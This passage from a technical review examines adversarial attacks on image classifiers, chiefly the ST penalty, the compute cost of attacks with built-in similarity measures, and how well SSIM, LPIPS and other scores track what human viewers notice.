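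Two smaller pieces of evidence bear on whether success and visibility conflict. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), DiffAttack was the hardest attack for viewers to detect but also had a low transfer rate, as one would expect from a fixed setting. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested, within each attack, whether the images that people found harder to recognise as altered fooled fewer models. For most attacks the correlation was close to zero, with no consistent sign, so an image that transfers widely need not be more visible.

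### ST: a penalty on the largest pixel change

Dai and colleagues designed their study around budget sweeps. They add a penalty to an existing transfer attack, and then check whether the result is any better than the original attack with its budget turned down. They call the modification ST, for "stealthy transfer". Its objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; -J(x+\delta,y)+\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

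where λ is the penalty weight. The hard limit ε stays in place, and the penalty discourages the noise from using all of it. Dai and colleagues chose the largest pixel change because they attribute the visible speckle to pixel values that sit at the limit.

A plain gradient of this penalty would push back only on whichever value is largest at the moment. ST avoids this by rewriting the penalty with a second vector z:

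$$\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_{\|z\|_1\le\lambda}\;\delta^\top z$$

For δ = (3, −1) and λ = 2, the best z spends its whole allowance on the first value. That gives z = (2, 0) and a product of 6, which is 2 × 3. The attack then updates the noise and this second vector, now called v, in turn:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha u_t-\alpha v_t\big),\qquad v_{t+1}=\Pi_1\big(v_t+\beta(2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)\big)$$

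Here u is the direction that the original attack supplies, such as MI-FGSM's momentum, and α and β are step sizes. The projection Π_ε clips the noise to the budget and the valid pixel range. The projection Π₁ brings v back to a total absolute size of at most λ by lowering every entry's absolute value by the same amount, stopping at zero. With λ = 4, for instance, it turns (6, 2, 1) into (4, 0, 0). The term 2δₜ₊₁ − δₜ looks one step ahead, by adding the latest change in the noise a second time. (The full method can also blend old and new values, but the default setting switches this off.)

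The effect appears in an invented example with three pixel values, where u is (3, 1, 0.5) at every step, α = β = 1, λ = 4 and the budget is 4.

| Step | Noise without the penalty | Noise with ST |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0.5) | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 3, 1.5) | (2, 2, 1.5) |
| 4 | (4, 4, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

ST reduces the largest value and leaves the small ones unchanged. If both attacks continue, however, they end at the same point, (4, 4, 4).

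When the gradient w is constant, noise whose largest change is t can raise the loss by at most t‖w‖₁, and the penalty subtracts λt from that gain. If λ is below ‖w‖₁, the best choice is therefore to change every value by the full budget, ε·sign(w), exactly as in FGSM. If λ is above ‖w‖₁, the best choice is no noise. This penalty could therefore never reshape the noise in the linear model from the section on scaling. Its benefit on real networks has to come from gradients that change during the attack and from stopping before every value has reached the limit.

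That fits two things Dai and colleagues observed. With ST, the largest change usually still equals the budget, so the penalty does not reduce the quantity it penalises. They suggest that it lowers the number of values at the limit instead. They also found that success collapses once λ gets large.

The theory behind the iteration gives little assurance about any particular run. It guarantees convergence for a smooth, convex problem if 1/α − β exceeds L/2, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. With the default values, α = 1.6/255 and β = 160, the left side is about −0.6, so the condition fails even when L is zero. A neural network's loss is also not convex, and the attack runs for only ten steps.

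### The penalty against a smaller budget

Dai and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, ten steps and a budget of 16 levels. They computed the noise on ResNet-50, the surrogate (the model that stands in for the target). Their success rate is an average over ResNet-50 and seven other models, including four with Transformer designs. Including the surrogate raises the average most for weak attacks. If PGD fooled ResNet-50 every time, its 32.0% average would mean a success rate of only about 22% on the seven unseen models.

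The table shows seven attacks at 16 levels, with and without ST. MS-SSIM is SSIM calculated at several image sizes, and DIM is the attack that Zhao and colleagues call DI.

| Attack | Success | Success with ST | LPIPS | LPIPS with ST | MS-SSIM | MS-SSIM with ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 32.31% | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 44.19% | 0.289 | 0.198 | 0.923 | 0.953 |
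| MDCSMI | 46.66% | 46.85% | 0.343 | 0.317 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| DIM | 57.05% | 57.20% | 0.296 | 0.220 | 0.912 | 0.941 |
| GRA | 74.69% | 75.15% | 0.262 | 0.213 | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.16% | 83.00% | 0.214 | 0.199 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| OPS | 96.10% | 95.66% | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.879 | 0.897 |

ST lowers LPIPS for every attack while success stays within two points, so each pair is close to a comparison at equal success. The reduction ranges from 31% for MI-FGSM to 7% for MDCSMEF. It is smallest for the two MDCS attacks, which already shrink the step for pixel values whose gradients have been large, so ST probably has less to correct.

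A more demanding test is whether ST does anything that a smaller budget would not. Dai and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with ST at a fixed budget of 16 levels, varying the penalty weight over a 50-fold range, and compared it with plain MI-FGSM at budgets from 2 to 16 levels. ST had the higher success rate at comparable visibility on the measures they plotted. They also varied the budget from 2 to 32 levels for MI-FGSM with and without ST, and ST was ahead at every budget. With four other attacks, it was ahead over most of the range. This is good evidence that the penalty changes the noise in a way that a smaller budget does not.

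These are transfer attacks, so the attacker cannot check whether fainter noise still works on the unseen target model, and a shared budget is the natural way to scale. A white-box attacker could search for the smallest multiplier that works on each image, which would make scaling a stronger baseline for ST.

The choice of penalty weight favours ST somewhat. Dai and colleagues tuned the weight for each attack on the same 1,000 images used for the results, choosing values from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS. This tuning is unlikely to explain much for MI-FGSM, because a wide range of weights worked well. They kept the ResNet-50 settings for a second surrogate, ViT-B/16, where the average LPIPS gain for PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS was 7.1%, against about 12% on ResNet-50. Dai and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to not retuning for the new surrogate.

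They also replaced the penalty on the largest change with one on the Euclidean norm or on the sum of absolute changes. With MI-FGSM, at success rates between 42% and 45%, LPIPS was 0.198 for the largest change, 0.241 for the sum of absolute changes, 0.258 for the Euclidean norm and 0.289 for the plain attack. The kind of penalty therefore matters at nearly equal success. But all three versions beat the plain attack, so something they share may also contribute. One possible reason is that the ST update steps along u itself, while MI-FGSM steps along the sign of u and so moves every pixel value by the same amount. The sum of absolute changes was the best of the three penalties on NIQE, a score for how natural an image looks without reference to the original.

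### Stronger attacks, turned down

The same budget sweeps contain a result that favours scaling. At 16 levels, PGD looks cleaner than the stronger attacks but succeeds only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reach 32% at much smaller budgets, where Dai and colleagues found that these attacks beat PGD on the reported measures without any penalty. They therefore call PGD's apparent advantage in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark an artefact of the fixed budget. The benchmark's TI and DI rows support this claim, but the estimate for MI suggests the claim may not hold for every attack that transfers better than PGD.

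The choice of attack also matters more than the penalty. To reach about 50% success, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22 levels, or 20 with ST. MDCSMEF needs 6 levels, with or without ST. At 16 levels, MI-FGSM with ST and plain MDCSMEF have similar LPIPS scores (0.198 and 0.214), but MI-FGSM with ST succeeds on 44% of attempts and MDCSMEF on 81%. An attacker who wanted fainter noise and could make only one change would gain more by replacing MI-FGSM than by adding the penalty to it.

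FID complicates this a little. It is 58 for MI-FGSM with ST and 112 for plain MDCSMEF at 16 levels, but their success rates are very different. These figures therefore don't show what MDCSMEF's FID would be after scaling down its noise to reach 44% success.

Dai and colleagues then compared their strongest combinations with three attacks that shape the noise in other ways:

- CAME, from Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Class Activation Mapping*, weights the noise at each pixel by how much that part of the picture contributes to the decisions of several models.
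- PS Attack, from Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation*, allows larger changes where a model of human vision predicts that people are less likely to notice them.
- TESSER, from Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, rescales the gradients for each image patch inside a Vision Transformer and blurs the altered image slightly at every step, which suppresses fine-grained noise.

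The first two set out to hide the noise. TESSER is a less natural comparison, because Guesmi and Shafique introduced the blur mainly to help the attack transfer and measured success rate at a single budget of 16 levels. Xia and colleagues' case for CAME also shows how comparing attacks at a fixed setting can mislead. They describe CAME's noise as nearly as hard to see as that of TPGD, the least visible attack in their tests. But TPGD's success rate was on average 37% lower than CAME's, so its noise may have been hard to see mostly because the attack was weak.

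The table compares the attacks at budgets where each succeeds about 63% of the time, with noise computed on ViT-B/16. Lower is better on both measures.

| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |

Both ST attacks beat all three rivals, though MDCSMEF's lead over TESSER on NIQE is negligible. PS Attack does worst, although it is the only one of the five that explicitly models what viewers notice. Its underlying attack probably transfers poorly, so it needs a large budget to reach 63%, and distributing the noise better can't make up for that.

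Without ST, OPS and MDCSMEF would probably still beat CAME. Dai and colleagues show the plain versions only as curves in this test, but their other figures allow an estimate. If ST's average 7.1% reduction in LPIPS on this surrogate also held at 63% success, plain OPS would have an LPIPS of about 0.045 and plain MDCSMEF about 0.122, both below CAME's 0.156. For OPS, the conclusion hardly depends on this estimate. ST would have to have reduced its LPIPS by 73% for plain OPS to be level with CAME, but on ResNet-50 the reduction was 12% for OPS and 31% at most for any attack. For MDCSMEF, the reduction would have to be 28%, against 7% on ResNet-50, so the conclusion is likely but less secure.

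Most of the advantage over the stealth attacks therefore comes from using a strong attack at a small budget. ST adds a smaller improvement, which is worth having if it has few drawbacks.

### Few tests put SSIM on this footing

ST's penalty is a pixel norm and doesn't depend on whether a change falls in a flat sky or a hedge. SSIM depends strongly on location, so ST's results are little evidence of how much SSIM would gain at equal success, and they don't put an upper limit on that gain. In the linear model, the largest-change penalty can't improve on FGSM's pattern, but a penalty with different weights for sky and hedge can improve on it greatly.

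Hameed and György came closest to a matched test of an SSIM term. They plotted success against a minimum required SSIM, which compares attacks at equal similarity instead of equal success but serves the same purpose. However, they mainly compared the SSIM attack with the elastic-net attack, which also builds its distance into the objective, so that comparison doesn't involve scaling.

Their PGD results are closer to scaling, but they don't allow a fair comparison. PGD took 20 steps, while the SSIM attack took thousands. Even with a budget of 20 levels, PGD left the best-defended network correct on at least 47% of images, while the SSIM attack fooled it on all of them. The two attacks never reached the same overall success rate. PGD might have come closer with more steps or restarts, or with a budget chosen separately for each image.

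Pochimireddy and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each attack worked, but only on a few small images. The SSIM limit in their formula does little besides set the length of each step.

Hybrid methods have mixed results when compared at equal success. DASH, which uses SSIM to learn how to blend older attacks, had a lower SSIM on CIFAR-10 than Carlini and Wagner's attack at the same success rate. He et al. did better by reshaping finished PGD noise, though searching for a smaller multiplier would probably have achieved part of their gain.

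Karli and colleagues may offer the most informative comparison, because they include a method close to plain scaling. Their mask, a crude rule about where noise belongs, lowered LPIPS no further than shrinking the finished noise in Euclidean distance did. Minimising LPIPS directly gave a score four times lower than either, but the visible improvement could be much smaller, because the attack was scored on the measure it minimised.

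## What does building it in cost in iterations and time?

The gain from a built-in term can be modest, so its price matters. For an attack with a similarity measure D in its objective, the cost per image is roughly

$$\text{cost}\approx R\times T\times(c_f+c_b+c_D)$$

Here R is the number of rounds spent searching for the weight, and T is the number of iterations in each round. One forward pass through the attacked model takes time c_f, one backward pass takes c_b, and computing the measure and its gradient takes c_D. Scaling the noise afterwards takes one run of T × (c_f + c_b), plus one forward pass for each multiplier tested.

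Ten PGD steps followed by a ten-step search for the multiplier take 20 forward and 10 backward passes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, takes up to 9,000 of each, or 600 times as many passes in total. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, that is 900 million passes instead of 1.5 million. Almost all of the gap comes from the number of rounds, R, and the iterations per round, T. ALMA adjusts its own weight, so R = 1, and its short version takes 100 passes of each kind, about seven times as many in total as scaled PGD.

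Iteration counts alone can mislead because attacks do different amounts of work per iteration. *AttackBench* notes that some attacks restart or search for settings inside a run. Others need more gradients. FAB, which uses a linear approximation of the model, needs a gradient for every label, so 100 iterations take 1,000 backward passes on a ten-label dataset and would take 100,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. *AttackBench* therefore counts passes through the model, stops any attack that exceeds 2,000 and keeps its best result so far. That limit would stop Carlini and Wagner's attack at the end of the first of its nine rounds.

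### Distance reached against passes spent

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with other attacks by counting passes through the model, because the count does not depend on the hardware or the quality of the code. They attacked 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and recorded the median distance at which each attack succeeded. For each dataset they used one ordinary model and two adversarially trained ones, and summarised the three medians by their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. With this mean, halving the distance counts equally on every model, however large that model's distances are.

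The geometric mean of several success rates falls further than the ordinary average when one rate is low. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack fooled three of four models on over 99.9% of images and the fourth on 2.6%. The geometric mean of those rates is 40%, and the ordinary average is 76%.

The table gives forward passes and median distances, with LPIPS multiplied by 100. All the attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. Those marked "Carlini and Wagner" use Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum but replace the Euclidean norm with the measure named.

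| Measure | Attack | CIFAR-10 passes | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet passes | ImageNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Carlini and Wagner | 6,658 | 0.47 | 4,950 | 2.07 |
| LPIPS | LPIPS attack with binary search | 1,118 | 5.39 | 1,211 | 5.79 |
| LPIPS | ALMA, short | 100 | 2.47 | 100 | 1.59 |
| LPIPS | ALMA, long | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1,000 | 1.13 |
| CIEDE2000 | Carlini and Wagner | 6,729 | 0.93 | 5,635 | 1.39 |
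| CIEDE2000 | PerC-AL, short | 201 | 2.87 | 201 | 3.55 |
| CIEDE2000 | PerC-AL, long | 2,001 | 2.72 | 2,001 | 3.42 |
| CIEDE2000 | ALMA, short | 100 | 1.09 | 100 | 0.75 |
| CIEDE2000 | ALMA, long | 1,000 | 0.78 | 1,000 | 0.63 |

On ImageNet, the short version of ALMA reached a lower LPIPS distance than Carlini and Wagner's attack with a fiftieth of the passes. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a lower distance than the long version of ALMA, 0.47 against 0.60.

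ALMA's ImageNet lead on LPIPS comes entirely from the ordinary ResNet-50, where its long version reached 0.24 and Carlini and Wagner's slow attack reached 2.39. The slow attack did better on the two adversarially trained models, with 2.22 against ALMA's 2.90 and 1.68 against 2.11. The slow attack's result on the ordinary model is odd, because an undefended model should need the least noise of the three. It used only 2,332 of the 9,000 forward passes available there, so its rounds probably ended before the search had settled. A better-tuned weight search might therefore narrow ALMA's lead.

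The case for ALMA is stronger with CIEDE2000. Its short version beat the slow attack on all three ImageNet models, and its long version also beat it on all three CIFAR-10 models. PerC-AL barely improved when run ten times longer, which fits the earlier finding that its code computed the wrong colour gradient.

### What ten times more iterations buy

For SSIM, Rony and colleagues had no other gradient-based attack to compare ALMA with, but they ran it at both lengths. Both versions fooled every model on every image. The table gives the median of 1 − SSIM, in units of 0.00001.

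| Dataset | Model | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on L∞ noise | 75 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained on Euclidean noise | 41 | 20 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | Trained on Euclidean noise | 16.13 | 5.58 |
| ImageNet | Trained on L∞ noise | 8.69 | 2.77 |

On the adversarially trained models, the longer run reduced the distance, 1 − SSIM, by a factor of two to about three. For faint noise, this distance grows with the square of the noise's amplitude, so a threefold reduction is like weakening the same pattern by a factor of about 1.7.

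The distances are also very small. If the noise were spread evenly over texture with a standard deviation of 40, a distance of 16.13 would mean a typical change of about 0.7 pixel levels, and 5.58 about 0.4. An 8-bit file cannot record fractions of a level, so saving the image would erase or distort much of what the extra 900 iterations had refined. Noise concentrated in a few places would survive better.

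Latent-HSJA, an attack that uses only the model's answers, looks for altered images right at the boundary between correct and incorrect answers. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) raised the attack's allowance from 360 to 7,200 queries per image, which brought the images closer to the originals (FID fell from 67.5 to 60.9). But the accuracy of the attacked ResNet-50 rose from 37.9% to 45.2%, because many images went back to the correct label once saved in 8 bits. An attacker who needs a usable file should stop earlier or leave a margin.

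More iterations also stop helping once an attack has converged. Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack reached a median distance of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with about 8,000 forward passes and also with 78,000. ALMA with LPIPS was still far from converged after 100 iterations. Increasing the number of iterations to 1,000 cut its distance from 6.76 to 1.01 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and from 7.66 to 1.82 on the other.

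### Scaling is not always the cheap option

Multiplying finished noise by a factor takes little computation, but rerunning the whole attack at each budget takes much more. Rony and colleagues ran a strong version of PGD, with a Euclidean budget, inside a binary search for the smallest budget that worked on each image. On CIFAR-10 this took 5,345 forward passes to reach a distance of 0.38, which ALMA matched with 1,000. On ImageNet it took 6,096 passes to reach 0.34, while ALMA reached 0.35 with 1,000.

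The comparison shows that putting the distance in the objective can take less computation than searching over budgets. The result would differ with a weaker PGD of ten steps, since ten reruns would take only 100 passes of each kind, though the noise would probably be larger. The distance here is a plain norm, so the comparison doesn't measure where the noise goes.

### The price of the measure itself

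The term c_D is usually small, but a poor choice of measure can make it dominate the other terms. Chen and colleagues timed their attack on electrocardiograms with three measures. Each iteration took 12.28 seconds of processor time with Soft-DTW, the differentiable version of dynamic time warping, and 0.05 seconds with either their smoothness penalty or the Euclidean norm. At those speeds, 1,000 iterations take 3.4 hours with Soft-DTW and 50 seconds with either of the others.

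Soft-DTW is slow because it fills a table with one cell for every pair of points in the two curves. These heart traces have about 9,000 points each, so the table has about 81 million cells. Each cell depends on cells filled earlier, which makes the computation hard to speed up on a graphics processor. The smoothness penalty needs only one pass over the 9,000 points.

LPIPS requires a second neural network, which the pass counts for ALMA leave out. Rony and colleagues counted only passes through the attacked model because everything else in an attack usually takes far less compute. That is less true of LPIPS, since each iteration also runs AlexNet forward and backward, and ALMA needs extra runs at the start to choose the length of its first step. AlexNet does roughly a sixth of ResNet-50's arithmetic on a 224 × 224 image, so it adds only modestly to the compute of attacking ResNet-50. With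 a very small target, AlexNet could take more compute than the attacked model. If the attacked model supplies the LPIPS features itself, one forward pass can serve both purposes, and the extra compute nearly disappears.

For SSIM, the original image's local means and variances stay fixed during the attack, so each iteration only averages three new maps over the windows: the altered image, its square, and its product with the original. Applying an 11 × 11 Gaussian window along rows and then columns takes 22 multiplications per value. That is about 10 million for all three maps of a 224 × 224 colour image, compared with about 4 billion for one forward pass of ResNet-50.

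Pham and colleagues chose correlation over SSIM partly because it takes less compute. But on a network the size of ResNet-50, it saves well under 1% of the compute for a pass, which is a weak reason to give up SSIM's sensitivity to where in the image the noise falls.

A measure can also raise T by ruling out the changes that would fool the model fastest. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) tested an extreme case, in which a mask confines the noise to part of the image. At a mask size of 0.25, PGD needed about 24 times as many iterations as it did without a mask, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about seven times as many. The range of the noise values also grew, to 3.9 times its unmasked width for PGD and 2.1 times for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A similarity term only discourages noise in a given place, so it should slow an attack less than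 a mask does, though the slowdown should still grow with the term's weight.

### Ways to save

The first way to reduce computation is to replace an inner optimisation with a formula. Pochimireddy and colleagues' fast SSIM attack does this and needs one gradient per iteration, the same as a Euclidean gradient step, but it loses most of SSIM's sensitivity to where the noise falls. They argue that subtracting SSIM from the loss would allow no such formula and might make the attack slower and less likely to converge. ALMA minimised 1 − SSIM with 100 gradients and never failed, which weakens their claim about speed and convergence.

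An attacker with many images can instead train a generator, a network that produces the noise in a single forward pass. Suppose that training takes 2 million passes and that a 100-iteration attack takes 200 per image. The generator then uses fewer passes in total after about 10,000 images, or after fewer images if training is faster. *Generate More Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Object Detection* lists long training as a main drawback of using generators to attack object detectors. Its method stops damaging the detector's inner features past a set point and cancels surplus noise, which made training four to six times faster. The premise is that further damage makes the noise more visible without helping it transfer, so the same change shortens training and reduces the noise.

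DASH, which blends older attacks, also trains only once, but it saves less because each new image still has to go through ten attacks at every stage.

A third approach changes only how the attack updates the noise. ST, the penalty on the largest pixel change, works this way. Dai and colleagues say it adds negligible computation but give no timings. The claim is plausible, because the main extra work is sorting the 150,528 pixel values at each step, which takes a few million comparisons. Tuning the penalty weight takes more work, but an attacker does it once per attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search starts afresh on every image. Dai and colleagues define the weight per pixel value so that one setting can carry over to images of another size. The step size for the penalty worked anywhere between 60 and 260.

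### Seconds on a real machine

When an attack spends nearly all its time running the attacked model, its total time closely follows the number of passes. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), PGD with one, five and ten steps took 162, 665 and 1,305 milliseconds against a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, or about 127 milliseconds for each extra step. The same paper lists 154 milliseconds for FGSM and 1.3 for one step of the Frank-Wolfe method, although both need a single gradient. A gap that wide almost certainly comes from the code or the timing and has little to do with the attacks, so it is useful to report pass counts as well as times.

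Pass counts are also a poor guide to running time when most of the work happens outside the attacked model, as it does in attacks built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* compares two versions of one such attack with the same number of queries to ResNet-50. The version that alternates between querying the model and removing noise took 6.4 seconds per image, while the version that runs all the remaining noise-removal steps before every query took 39.8 seconds. On a slower graphics card, doubling the alternating version's queries from 360 to 720 raised its time only from 10.3 to 12.2 seconds.

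Dai and colleagues estimate that DiffAttack, a well-known diffusion-based attack, is about ten times as computationally demanding as the attack it builds on. Measured ratios depend heavily on which attack it is compared with. In tests for *Latent Transfer Attack*, DiffAttack took 68.4 seconds per image, 129 times as long as the fastest pixel-based attack (0.53 seconds) but only three times as long as the slowest (22.7 seconds). DiffAttack took 18.3 seconds on the L40 graphics card used for *Score-based Black-box Attack* and 10.9 seconds on a newer card, so times from different papers are not comparable.

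The L40 tests also give some idea of what an attack gains from the time it takes. The table shows each attack's time, the average accuracy of eleven target models on its images, and FID. On unaltered images, accuracy was 89.4% and FID was 57.8. PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM change pixels directly, while DiffAttack and ACA use a diffusion model.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
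| PI-FGSM | 0.09 | 44.3% | 94.0 |
| S²I-FGSM | 1.2 | 41.9% | 77.2 |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 115.3 | 38.6% | 64.8 |

The four attacks are nearly equal in strength, so their FID scores are fairly comparable. DiffAttack takes 15 times as long as S²I-FGSM and removes about 60% of its excess FID over unaltered images. ACA takes six times as long as DiffAttack and lowers FID by another 0.6. The two pixel-based attacks might have scored better with a smaller perturbation budget, though with less success, and testing this would have taken seconds.

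## Does a high similarity score mean that people cannot see the change?

Most of the comparisons so far have used a similarity score to estimate what a viewer would notice. This works fairly well for ordinary noise, where a lower SSIM usually means a worse picture. It is less reliable when an attack has optimised the score, because the attack can get a high score with noise that people see but the score barely reflects.

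### How an optimiser gets past a measure

Take two pixels again, and suppose that people notice changes to either pixel equally, so the true visibility is δ₁² + δ₂². The attacker's measure is δ₁² + 0.01δ₂², which gives the second pixel too little weight. For random noise of typical size s on both pixels, the measure averages 1.01s² and the true visibility averages 2s². Both averages rise and fall with s, so the measure would appear to work well in a test on ordinary noise.

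Now suppose an attack succeeds when the two changes add up to 10. Spreading the noise evenly, as (5, 5), gives a measured visibility of 25.25 and a true visibility of 50. An attack that minimises the measure ends at about (0.1, 9.9), where the measured visibility is 0.99, about 25 times lower, but the true visibility is 98, nearly twice as high.

Scaling cannot do this because, for a fixed pattern, a better score always means fainter noise. Halving (5, 5), for example, divides both numbers by four. The measure may still be wrong about which of two patterns is easier to see, but scaling does not search for patterns where the measure is wrong.

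A picture can have a high SSIM score despite a visible change because the score is an average over windows. In a 224 × 224 picture, a 10 × 10 square away from the edges touches 400 of the 45,796 windows. If SSIM fell to zero in all 400, the average would still be 0.991, even though the square could be obvious. Sharif and colleagues found a similar problem in photographs. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the SSIM between the original and the swapped picture was 0.95. Adding random noise to the original gave a lower score of 0.87, though the picture still showed the same person.

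The visible changes that LPIPS misses are harder to predict, because they can be anything that its underlying network's features respond to only weakly. The LPIPS attack in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* was about as noticeable to viewers as older attacks, but a stronger optimiser might find more of the changes that LPIPS misses. Mistakes in the code can also misdirect an optimiser, as the faulty colour formula did in PerC-AL.

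Feature distances taken from the attacked network can also err in the other direction, making an attack look more visible than it is. Sen and colleagues measured how far the features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 had moved when people first noticed a change to a photograph of a macaw. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red specks and 13.6 for PGD noise. They had made the PGD noise to fool Inception v3, so the network's features had moved a long way before people noticed a difference.

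### What people noticed

Sharif and colleagues ran three studies with 399 people in total, in which separate groups labeled the original and the altered pictures. In one study, they altered handwritten digits in two ways. A standard attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average, and people still read 97% of the digits correctly. A member of the team also edited digits by hand, trying to mislead both people and the model with as few changes as possible. These edits changed only 4.5% of the pixels, but people read just 3% of the digits correctly. Since the pixel counts were nearly the same, the difference came from the aim of the changes.

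In a test by Sharif and colleagues, raising SSIM during an attack helped people label the pictures correctly, but they still made more mistakes than on the originals. The attack ran PGD on small photographs with a limit of 0.1, or about 25 levels, and nudged the picture towards higher SSIM after each step. People labelled 79% of the results correctly, compared with 36% when the nudges lowered SSIM instead and 91% for the originals.

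Labelling only shows whether people can still recognise the content. Sen and colleagues tested when people first notice a change, using three photographs and ten kinds of perturbation. If a measure matched perception, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would have the same score. They compared two perturbations of a panda photograph, FGSM noise and a change that raised all the dark values and lowered all the light ones. The SSIM scores at which people first noticed each change differed significantly (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹). SSIM was therefore inaccurate even though neither perturbation had been optimised to exploit it.

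Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the pixel 3-norm (the cube root of the summed cubes of the changes) varied least at the point where people noticed the change, but it still varied considerably. Eight of the ten perturbations were artificial patterns such as boxes and dots, so this ranking may not hold for attack noise.

Clements and Lao, in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, compared SSIM with people's ratings of attacked images. They changed PGD so that a map of the image guides each step within the usual pixel limit. One version uses an SSIM map, another uses local variance, and a third discourages pixels from crossing the thresholds that separate groups of similar values. The 86 participants rated the damage from 1 (best) to 5. The CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained.

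| Attack | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | Rating, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, ImageNet | Rating, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.885 | 3.87 | 0.958 | 2.24 |
| Guided by clusters | 0.936 | 2.99 | 0.969 | 1.94 |
| Guided by local variance | 0.980 | 2.90 | 0.975 | 1.58 |
| Guided by SSIM | 0.948 | 2.92 | 0.961 | 1.67 |

On CIFAR-10, people could still see the change in pictures with an average SSIM of 0.980. They rated these pictures 2.90, close to the middle grade, which means "slightly annoying" on the usual version of this scale. On ImageNet, PGD and the SSIM-guided attack have almost the same SSIM, but people rated the SSIM-guided pictures clearly better. The cluster-guided attack has a higher SSIM than the SSIM-guided one but a worse rating.

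The ImageNet ratings probably apply to stronger noise than the noise in the paper's main example. Clements and Lao give a limit of 0.03 for their ImageNet pictures, but the table's average error for the four attacks is between 0.055 and 0.072, and noise within that limit cannot produce errors that large.

In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (2022), Xu, Tao and Zhang tested 37 attack settings on 252 people. Their own attack limits how much each neuron's activation in a chosen layer may change, relative to its usual range, but does not limit pixel changes. Viewers saw an original image and its altered version for five seconds and picked the one that looked unreal. Each setting had 100 pairs, and three viewers judged each pair. If viewers cannot tell the two images apart, they mistake the altered one for the real one 50% of the time.

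At a setting that fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 almost every time, viewers took the altered picture for the real one in 36% of 300 votes. Xu and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible, but viewers did better than chance at telling the pictures apart. If they had all been guessing, the rate would rarely have been more than about six points from 50%. If each viewer either spots the altered picture or guesses, a rate of 36% means that about 28% spotted it. That is still a good result for an attack this strong. A pixel attack with a budget of about 5 levels fooled viewers about as often, but it fooled the network only 37% of the time.

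Xu and colleagues also scored their pictures with SSIM, which ranked the attacks in broadly the same order as viewers did. SSIM therefore seems useful for separating clearly different attacks, but it is less dependable for small differences or for attacks that optimise it.

Viewers' judgements can also depend heavily on how hard the network is to fool. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) presents attacks that alter colour and texture with large pixel changes. Viewers preferred the altered picture 48% of the time for the colour attack and 44% when the changes were larger, which was not a statistically significant drop. For an ordinary pixel attack, the rate fell from 50% to 33% when the limit on pixel changes rose to about 87 levels. But when Xu and colleagues ran the colour and texture method for 500 steps against their adversarially trained network, it succeeded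 every time and only 4% of viewers took its pictures for real.

### When measures disagree

In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alter personal photographs so that video generators cannot animate them convincingly. They add noise to two colour channels, leaving lightness alone, and then to the low frequencies. Their method had the worst SSIM of the six they compared, at 0.80 against 0.82 to 0.86 for the others, but the third-best LPIPS, at 0.200 in a range from 0.191 to 0.271. They argue that SSIM emphasises structure in the red, green and blue values and so penalises colour changes that people hardly notice.

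That may be right, but Vu and colleagues did not test it with viewers, and colour is not the only possible cause. As printed, their algorithm also removes all but the lowest 25% of the picture's own frequencies before it limits the pixel changes. This would soften fine texture, which would justify a lower SSIM score. Computing SSIM on lightness alone would help separate the two explanations, because the colour noise should then have little effect on the score. LPIPS is part of the loss that the method optimises, so the LPIPS result is not independent evidence either.

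The choice of measure can change which attack looks best. Dai and colleagues scored their attacks with nine measures. Some compare the altered picture with its original, some judge the altered picture alone, and FID compares whole sets of pictures. Adding their penalty to PGD improved the scores on eight measures but worsened FID. The penalty on the sum of absolute changes had the best NIQE (7.68), but the penalty on the largest change, with a NIQE of 10.36, did better on the other eight measures.

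### Reading a score against harmless edits

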